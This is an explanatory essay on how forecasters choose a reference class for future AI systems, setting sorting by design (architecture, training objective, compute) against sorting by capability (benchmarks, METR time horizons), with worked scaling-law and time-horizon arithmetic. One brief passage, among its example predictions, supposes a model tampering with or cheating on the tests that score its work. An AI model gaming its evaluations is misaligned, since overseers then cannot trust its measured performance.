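# Deciding whether a future AI system belongs in the same class as today's: how it is built versus what it can do

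## The problem of choosing a class for a future AI system

Forecasters extrapolate from how today's AI models have improved, or how they behave in tests, to models that nobody has built yet. This works only if the new model is the same kind of thing as the old ones. The set of cases whose record a forecaster uses to predict a new case is called the reference class. For AI, there are two quite different ways to decide what belongs in that class: by how a system is built or by what it can do.

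Suppose a model released in 2027 can finish software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a working week, and its internal design differs from the one that nearly all of today's language models share. The new design is speculative, but the week-long tasks are close to what models can already do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models can complete tasks with checkable answers that would take skilled humans up to 27 hours, and finds that this figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach 40 hours in about two months.

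Suppose someone wants to know when a successor to this model will handle a task that takes a person a month. A forecaster who classes systems by task length groups the model with systems going back to 2019 and measures how fast the length of the tasks they can handle has grown. At that rate, going from one week of work to a month, or about four weeks, takes two doublings, which is roughly seven months. A forecaster who classes systems by design objects that all the earlier systems share one design and that this model is the only one so far with the new design. She might look up how fast other new designs improved after their debut, or she might decline to give a date at all. Both forecasters have their facts right, but they disagree about which class the model belongs to.

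### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, in *The Logic of Chance*, with a made-up example. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, and that nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. Both statistics apply to him, but the first is a reason to stay away and the second is a reason to go. If Englishmen with consumption are a small enough share of both groups, all of them could thrive in Madeira, or all of them could get sicker there, and both statistics would still hold.

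If a proportion $p$ of the members of class $C$ have some property, and we know only that a case belongs to $C$, then $p$ is a sensible estimate of the chance that the case has the property. But the case also belongs to $D$, where the proportion is $q$, and to countless other classes. Hans Reichenbach, who took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, proposed the practical rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrowing a class makes its members more like the case in question but leaves fewer of them to count. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem of choosing a class affects the other main accounts of probability as well as frequency theories. He concluded that the basic notion is probability *given* some condition, so a question about the chance of an event is incomplete unless it states a condition.

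The narrowest class that includes the 2027 model contains only that model. To learn from the record of other systems, a forecaster has to ignore some of the model's properties. The two ways of sorting AI systems, by how they are built and by what they can do, differ in which properties they ignore.

- The **structural criterion** puts systems in one class when they are built alike: the same architecture, training objective and compute regime (the next few paragraphs explain these). Their scores may differ as much as they like.
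- The **functional criterion** puts systems in one class when a capability measure can place them on one scale, however they are built.

Neither criterion fixes how wide the class should be. "Transformers" and "large neural networks that learned from text" are both structural classes, but the first excludes the 2027 model and the second probably includes it. Venn's Englishmen in Madeira make up a population with a more or less stable proportion, whereas AI models arrive in order, most of them better than the last. A forecaster therefore usually gets a trend from the class.

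### What there is to compare

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input, turned into lists of numbers, passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the error in the output. The network's architecture is what the layers compute and how they connect.

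The transformer has been the dominant architecture since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. At each layer, it updates every token's list with a weighted mix of the other tokens' lists, using weights computed from the content. This operation is called attention. A new architecture might replace attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates as it processes the text.

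What a network learns also depends on its training objective. In pretraining, the objective is to predict each next token in a huge body of text. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its error on that token is $-\log p$, and training lowers the average error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Companies now usually pretrain a model and then apply reinforcement learning. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to work through long chains of thought before it answers. It can have the same architecture as a model that answers straight away.

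Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes, which researchers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). For pretraining a transformer, a common rule of thumb is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of forecasting methods. Two models with the same total training compute can still divide it very differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and one can use far more compute than the other each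 time it runs. The term "compute regime" covers both how much computation a model uses, in training and when it runs, and what that computation is used for.

The 2027 model differs from today's in architecture but may well have the same objective and compute regime. The definition doesn't determine whether one mismatch out of three puts it in a different class.

The basic tool for comparing systems by what they can do is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once scores bunch together near the top, a benchmark hardly separates a good system from a better one. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and by 2024 several models had passed 86%, with human experts near 90%. Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%), measured by how long the task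 takes skilled humans. It has no fixed maximum in principle, but in practice somebody has to keep supplying longer tasks.

### Jumps and changes of slope

When people ask whether a new kind of system will "continue the trend", they can mean two things, and the difference is easiest to see in a formula. If a time horizon grows exponentially from a starting level $H_0$, then after $t$ days it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d},$$

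where $d$ is the doubling time in days. Plotted on a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. $H_0$ sets how high the line sits and $1/d$ sets how steep it is. Continuity of level means that the new system lands where the old line, carried forward, would have put it: no jump in the measure. Continuity of rate means that the line is as steep afterwards as before: no change of slope. A new system can satisfy either without the other.

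A new architecture can break from the trend in level or in rate, and the two affect a forecast differently. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and a new architecture brings a one-off doubling, every later milestone comes 131 days early, including both the month-long task and the year-long task. If the new architecture instead lands exactly on the trend line but cuts the doubling time to 89 days, the first doubling comes 42 days early, the fifth comes 210 days early, and the gap keeps growing. On release day, this second architecture looks like a continuation of the trend. One on-trend model is therefore decent evidence about the level but almost no evidence about the rate.

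Those two doubling times are real ones. METR (2026), the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, re-estimated its trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. It got a doubling time of 196 days when it fitted all the models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. It estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Extending that to the end of 2026 at the three rates gives about 22, 45 and 124 hours. These forecasts use the same measure and differ only in how far back the class of models reaches. Sarma and colleagues face the same choice. They project that agents able to carry out week-long subprojects will arrive in the late 2020s at the long-run rate, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 at the recent one.

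In 2025, AI progress sped up without any very large jumps in capability. AI companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, a clear structural change. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that this would bring models to an eight-hour time horizon by that August, but GPT-5 reached only 138 minutes on METR's task set of the time (214 on the later one). The time horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

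A jump is harder to tell from a change of slope when the data are recent. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and thought the points fitted about as well with a jump when Anthropic moved to a larger family of models, plus a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a jump *alone*, so the two readings are closer than they sound, but their predictions differ a year out. This is one person's redrawing, so it deserves modest weight. Outsiders can't do much better, because Anthropic redacted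 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Forecasters also know the doubling time more precisely than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor, and the trend line moves up without changing slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler names one such bias (stronger people attempting the harder tasks) that cannot be tested with the public data. The choice of tasks can also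 change the slope. METR's new task set reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

### Writing down the prediction first

Before choosing a class, a forecaster should write down what the forecast is about. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that had the right amount of detail. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of that year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Because she had specified the measure, the success rate, the date and the spread, she could say by early March, when a new model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, that the forecast looked much too low.

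For the 2027 model, four written predictions might run like this:

- **A level by a date.** By the end of 2028 some public system will complete half of a set of month-long software tasks.
- **A rate.** Over the two years after release, the time horizon of systems with the new architecture will double every three to five months.
- **A cost.** Running the model on a week-long task will cost less than $500.
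- **A behaviour.** The model will not tamper with the tests that score its work.

A class that is useful for one of these predictions can be useless for another. The prediction about level concerns only what *some* system will do, so a long record of systems with mixed designs is direct evidence for it. The prediction about rate concerns one architecture, and a rate can't be estimated from a class with only one member. To predict cost, the forecaster needs a record of prices or compute per task. A list of time horizons isn't enough, because two systems can finish the same task with very different amounts of computation. Behaviour is hard to predict with either criterion, because a capability scale does not rank systems by honesty, and two transformers trained on different rewards may behave quite differently on a test they could cheat on.

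The tasks also need to be specified. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results on checkable coding tasks may be a poor guide to performance on that sort of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap for ordinary work inside AI companies. He compared time horizons inferred from general benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use the models. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The inferred horizons are estimates based on other estimates, so these ratios are uncertain, but a large gap would remain even if they were five times too big.

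Forecasts also depend on what counts as the event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when its effects appear in productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Wording alone can also shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

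## Sorting systems by how they are built

Once the prediction is written down, a forecaster who sorts by structure compares systems on the features the structural criterion specifies, which are architecture, training objective and compute regime. Before placing each system, she has to decide for herself how big a difference counts, and most of the verdicts depend on that choice.

Suppose she wants to know which systems belong with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. She could use any of these classes, each of which sits inside the one above it:

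- **Broad:** neural networks that learned mainly from human text.
- **Medium:** transformers that learned in pretraining to predict the next token, whatever training came afterwards.
- **Narrow:** members of the medium class that then went through a lot of reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and that use a lot of compute each time they run.

She might compare o1 with several other kinds of system. A team of agents is several copies of a model that split up a job. They run in a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and takes it through the work step by step. A hybrid language model uses attention in some layers and, in the others, a fixed-size memory that needs less computation. A diffusion language model learns by restoring tokens masked during training, and it writes by starting from a fully masked text and filling it in over several steps, in any order. A continual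 learner would keep adjusting its parameters while it works, whereas today's models normally stop changing when training ends.

| System | Architecture | Training objective | Compute regime | Narrowest class it shares with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Transformer | Predict the next token | Almost all pretraining | Medium |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Transformer, details secret | Next token, then tuning on human ratings | Mostly pretraining, as far as outsiders know | Medium |
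| o1 (2024) | Presumably a transformer | Next token, then reward for solved tasks | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, long runs | (o1 itself) |
| Team of agents (2026) | Copies of a reasoning model, plus a scaffold | Same as o1 for each copy | Very heavy use while running | Narrow for each copy, unclear for the team |
| Hybrid language model | Attention mixed with fixed-size memory | Can be the same as o1 | Can be the same as o1 | Broad |
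| Diffusion language model | Transformer with attention in both directions | Restore masked tokens | More data for each parameter | Broad |
| Continual learner (hypothetical) | Unknown | Unknown, but still learning after release | Training never stops | Broad at most |

The broad class includes every system in the table, with some doubt about the last row. The medium class includes four systems and the narrow class two. The forecaster has a record going back to 2019 if she uses the medium class, and about two years if she uses the narrow class. The imaginary 2027 model with a new architecture is classified like the hybrid, so she can compare it with o1 only if she uses the broad class.

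The team of agents is hard to classify for another reason. Each copy has the same parameters as the single model. Only the scaffold software and the number of copies are new, and none of the three features covers either. If the scaffold counts as architecture, every update to it starts a new class. If it doesn't, one chatbot and a hundred coordinated copies of it count as the same system, although the hundred can get far more done.

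### What a class of similar designs can predict

The payoff for sorting this way is that systems built alike can follow one formula. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, established such laws for language models, mostly transformers. The best-known version came two years later, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted

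$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $L$ is the average error on the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is a floor: even a perfect predictor would make this much error, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the error that comes from the network's limited size, and the third is the error that comes from its limited training. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it.

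The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $a = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $b = 0.28$. These were somewhat inaccurate because the original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had increased the error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The new constants were $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $a = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $b = 0.3658$.

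A prediction with these constants takes a few lines. DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For roughly the same compute it could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

$$L_{\text{Gopher}} = 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 \approx 2.000,$$
$$L_{\text{smaller}} = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 \approx 1.974.$$

The smaller model's size raises its error a little, but training on more text lowers it by more. An error of 2.000 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5% on geometric average, and 1.974 means about 13.9%. The floor's standard error of 0.03 is as large as the gap between the models, but the floor is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. With the original constants, the gap is about twice as large and the smaller model still has the lower error.

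DeepMind trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. In one of the team's three sets of runs, the largest run used $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and Gopher's training used about 190 times that. The pattern from the small runs held that far because the large model was the same kind of system as the small ones.

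An extrapolation can fail even within the same family of systems, though. Kaplan and colleagues had also studied transformers, and they advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Many of the models Kaplan's team trained had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the team used the same training schedule for all of them, even when it took results from partway through a run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

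The formula also doesn't include dates. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between size and data, the refitted law gives an error of about 1.921. If training compute keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, a tenfold increase will take 15 to 20 months. Halving the part of the error above the floor would take about 50 times the compute. The forecaster must extrapolate both error and compute, and the structural class supports only the error extrapolation.

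The Chinchilla law is no longer a reliable guide to what developers do. Its best-known rule, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is optimal only for minimizing training error on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers often train a small model on much more data than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. They also use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which the law doesn't cover.

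### Error and ability

The four predictions in the previous section were about task length, progress, cost and behaviour, and none was about error on the next token. That error can be only loosely connected to performance on other tasks. Chinchilla's predicted error was 0.026 lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, a difference nobody could have calculated from the formula. Of the 57 subjects in that test, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51, the same on two and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

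*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also warns that error can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. To predict ability from error, a forecaster also has to fit the relationship between error and test scores, using models for which she has both. That relationship doesn't hold for reasoning models. A reasoning model and the plain model its developer started from share a pretraining run, so the law gives them the same error, but the reasoning model can solve many more problems.

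### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Researchers have started to look for laws that cover this second stage of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question. They measured the pass rate $R$, the share of attempts at held-out mathematics problems that a model gets right, and fitted it to the compute $C$ spent on reinforcement learning:

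$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}.$$

The pass rate starts at $R_0$ and levels off at $R_{\max}$. It has made half of this gain when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. If $k$ is 1, it has made three quarters of the gain when compute is three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% when compute is nine times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

The team tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The results followed the predicted curve closely. A pass rate is also much closer than next-token error to what people want to know, although the problems used to measure it came from the same collection as the training problems.

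The class that supports this prediction is very narrow. Khatri and colleagues found that training recipes differ in their ceilings, and that a recipe that is ahead at a small budget can fall behind at a large one. The ceiling is the most important number in the formula, and in one experiment its fitted value rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when they used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, a detail that a table of architectures would leave out.

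The range over which these predictions have been tested is also short. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the curve above with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the observed data almost perfectly but diverge at higher compute, where the simpler law must eventually fail because a pass rate can't go above 100%. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics, and noisier for coding and planning. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. Predicting the next generation of reasoning models from the last would therefore mean extrapolating well past the range that anyone has checked.

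### Which differences should split a class

The arithmetic example suggests that any detail might matter, but a forecaster who splits on every detail is back to putting each system in its own class. A better rule would identify which differences justify a separate class. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing such a rule, although its subject is where the gains in training efficiency since 2012 came from.

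Researchers trained small language models of several designs at a range of sizes and compared how quickly the error fell as compute grew. One was an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Another was a modern transformer, and a third was a "retro" transformer without several improvements that developers have adopted since 2017.

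The modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate as training compute grew. The newer parts reduced the compute needed for training by a roughly constant factor at every scale. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

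When a trend is plotted against compute instead of time, a new component that multiplies efficiency by a constant shifts the line without changing its slope, so a forecaster can keep the old class. A component that changes the exponent changes the slope, so the forecaster needs a new class. By this rule, the 2017 and 2025 transformers belong in the same class and the LSTM belongs in a different one.

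The choice also affects how fast progress seems. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, so when the LSTM is the baseline, every larger transformer looks like an algorithmic advance, even if the algorithm hasn't changed. Measured against an earlier transformer, the same models may show no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, the move to transformers and the move to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training data.

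Their models had at most 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so the larger gaps are extrapolations. The test still takes little compute, because whoever builds the 2027 model can train small versions at several sizes and check whether the exponent matches.

Diffusion language models are an intermediate case. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits the Chinchilla formula to them. Both exponents are about 0.38, close to the refitted ones for ordinary models, and in both families the best model size and the best amount of data grow in proportion. The constants are quite different, with $A$ about 800 and $B$ about 4,600. A diffusion model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on about 825 billion tokens, against about 205 billion for an ordinary one. The floor is also higher, at about 2.41, but diffusion training minimises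 an upper bound on the error, so the two floors aren't directly comparable. Chinchilla's rule would have correctly predicted that size and data grow in proportion for diffusion models, but it would have underestimated the amount of data by a factor of about four.

Finding a power law in a new design is weak evidence that the design belongs with transformers, because very different systems also follow power laws. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds them for the best model size, batch size and learning rate in reinforcement learning outside language models, and other researchers have found them in image recognition.

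### A paradigm that nobody has found yet

Small test runs are possible only for a design that exists, and some researchers expect the most important future systems to come from one that hasn't been invented yet. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms with AI safety in mind, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never scale to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. He thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

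His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, that let humans invent farming, science and computers. In his view, language models get most of their power from imitating human text, so they become useful quickly but are then limited by what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, so it would take a long time to become useful, but after that very little would separate it from superintelligence. Byrnes guesses that this last step would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years, and that training would need about one gaming graphics card's worth of hardware.

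If he is right, no class defined by how today's systems are built will include the future system that matters. He points out that the 2020 scaling curves for LSTMs and transformers already don't overlap, and concludes that today's curves of compute against performance are "just irrelevant" to the next paradigm. Classifying systems by capability wouldn't help much either, because a system that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer later.

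Byrnes admits that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years before. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and (arguably) nuclear chain reactions, but his main answer is again that the cortex is a working learning algorithm that nobody has yet figured out.

A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that a new paradigm might come but disputes that it would arrive suddenly. The commenter argues that somebody will have a weaker, less efficient version before anybody has a complete one. Developers would run it on very large clusters and probably combine it with language models, so its early results would blend into existing trends, though they might bend them. A system that fits on a gaming card would come more than a year after a much more expensive one that automates large parts of AI research. The commenter adds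 that the core of a modern language model would also fit in a 30-page guide, yet it still took years to develop. Even AlphaZero, the game-playing system Byrnes uses as an analogy, would have needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player.

Another commenter argues that because evolution works in small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful on its own when it appeared, so partial copies should be useful too. A third objects that engineers who take apart a steam engine and copy it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

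Byrnes answers that weak early versions will exist but won't matter, because nobody pays attention to a new paradigm until it does something language models can't. By then, he thinks, it is nearly finished. He also doubts that mixing in imitation would help, since the result would be no better than a language model.

The disagreement depends on whether half-finished versions of the new design are useful enough to show up in the trends. Researchers have measured only one such replacement in detail, from LSTMs to transformers, and it supports each side to some extent. The curves were different, as Byrnes stresses, but the transformer's advantage was modest at small scale and grew as developers used more compute, as the reply implies. I would not put much weight on one case, and transformers kept the same objective and the same kind of data as LSTMs, whereas Byrnes expects both to change.

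### Classing by common ancestor

Both sides of that argument treat a new paradigm as something that either has arrived or hasn't. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) draws a family tree of AI: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He then treats the difference between a future system and today's models as a matter of degree, measured by how far back their last common ancestor is.

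On this tree, o1 and GPT-4 are close relatives. A diffusion language model is more distantly related, through the 2017 transformer, although it falls outside the medium class above. Byrnes's brain-like system would probably branch off near deep learning or earlier.

Alexander then estimates how long the next big branch will take, with a rule of thumb called Lindy's law: something that has lasted $t$ years will probably last about $t$ more. In its usual form, the chance that a replacement arrives within the next $x$ years is

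$$P(x) = \frac{x}{t + x}.$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. Judging by that age, there is an even chance that something equally important will arrive within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a change as big as deep learning, the chance is even within 16 years and 25% within about five. People who think AI needs a new paradigm therefore can't assume that one is far away.

The answer depends on which branches count. If chain-of-thought reasoning was a paradigm, $t$ is only two years, and there are even odds of another paradigm within two years. The fineness problem now applies to events instead of systems. A tree is also too neat for technology because lineages merge. A hybrid model, for example, descends from both the transformer and older networks with a running memory. The size of a branch is a poor guide to its effects, since the trend in time horizons steepened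 around the time of the very small branch that produced reasoning models.

Alexander's other argument is that developers will turn to a new paradigm only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then continue from that point at the same rate. The starting point is plausible, but the rate is harder to defend because LSTMs and transformers improved at different rates. He also notes that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, and that a new design in 2030 would have huge amounts of compute available immediately, which is a reason to expect it to improve faster than transformers did.

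### Designs that companies keep secret

Forecasters often don't know enough about how systems work to sort them this way. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI wrote that the model was a transformer that had learned to predict the next token, but withheld its size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. An outsider can put GPT-4 in the medium class but can't classify it much more precisely. Gundlach and colleagues had the same difficulty with past models, because for many of them it is unclear what balance of size and data the developers chose.

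Reinforcement learning is even harder to see from outside. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, disclosed that it used 100,000 GPU-hours to train its reasoning model R1-Zero this way, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. For o3, the only disclosure is that it took more than ten times as much as o1, whose figure is also unknown. Releasing a model's parameters reveals its architecture, but not how much compute went into the training or what the rewards were.

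Secrecy therefore limits how finely outsiders can classify systems, especially by recent changes. If a company replaced attention with something else in its next model, it wouldn't have to tell anyone, and forecasters might go on counting the model as a transformer. The company's own staff can train small versions and compare the exponents, while outsiders have to rely on announcements, leaks and whatever they can infer from prices and speed. A method that a laboratory discovered last year and kept to itself doesn't appear on Alexander's tree.

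## Sorting systems by what they can do

An outsider who can't see how a company built its model can still give the model tasks and count how many it finishes. A forecaster who uses the functional criterion needs no other information. Engineers sorted machines this way well before anyone tried it on language models.

### A century of machines with the same job

In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, two researchers at MIT, measured a century of progress in information technology by function, which Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, defines as what a device does. Most earlier studies had followed one type of device. Koh and Magee measured how well technology stored, moved and transformed information, in each case dividing an output by a scarce resource, as in calculations per second per dollar.

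*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) reports that calculations per second grew by about 37% a year between 1890 and 2004, doubling roughly every two years. The trend continued without a break through mechanical calculators, vacuum-tube computers and microchips. When Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace, he had only a few years of data on chips. Someone who grouped machines by what they do would have had 75 years of data, and Magee argues that Moore was unknowingly extending a trend that had already covered seven orders of magnitude.

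Koh and Magee attribute the steady rates to accumulated knowledge. Each improvement builds on everything engineers already know, so the more they know, the bigger the next improvement. This assumes that a new approach draws on the same knowledge as the old one. If it doesn't, they write, the rate of progress might change.

Such a change happened in radio. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, found that the speed of wireless transmission grew by about 5% a year until the late 1970s, when engineers began to divide territory into small cells, and by about 50% a year after that. The speed itself didn't jump at the changeover. Later transitions, including the one from analogue to digital, produced no visible jump or change in growth rate.

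Koh and Magee concluded that grouping by function is less useful for energy, because no single rate of improvement describes all the technologies that store it. Batteries, flywheels and capacitors can all be measured in watt-hours per kilogram, but on that scale batteries improved by about 3% a year, flywheels by 11% and capacitors by 15%, and capacitors were still about a hundred times worse than the best batteries. Koh and Magee also warned that their approach is a poor tool for short-term forecasts or for forecasts about a particular device. They fitted their lines to the best performance available at each date, so each line tracks whichever technology led at the time.

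### Timing people

METR's time horizon measures what AI systems can do, much as calculations per second did for computers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can score. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person about three seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30, using a graphics chip.

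Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which don't make a thousand-hour task because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks under time pressure. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The geometric mean suits these data because people's times differ by multiples. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. When nobody produced a usable time for a task, METR's staff estimated one.

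METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A "one-hour task" may therefore take an experienced employee only a few minutes.

### Fitting the curve

The AI system gets the same tasks. METR puts the model in a scaffold, has it attempt each task about eight times, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results:

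$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the system completes a task that takes people $t$ minutes. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and it equals one half when $x$ is zero. That happens when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use when rewritten as odds:

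$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

For each system, METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other, so that ten versions of the same puzzle don't count ten times.

Take $h = 320$ minutes, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, and suppose for illustration that $\beta = 0.7$. On a one-hour task the odds of success are $(320/60)^{0.7} \approx 3.2$ to 1, a probability of about 76%. On a 40-hour task the probability is about 20%.

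To find the task length for any other success rate, solve the formula for $t$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For 80% success this gives $320 \times 0.25^{1/0.7} \approx 44$ minutes, so the system is reliable only on tasks about a seventh as long as its 50% horizon. With $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon would be 80 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a $\beta$ of about 1.

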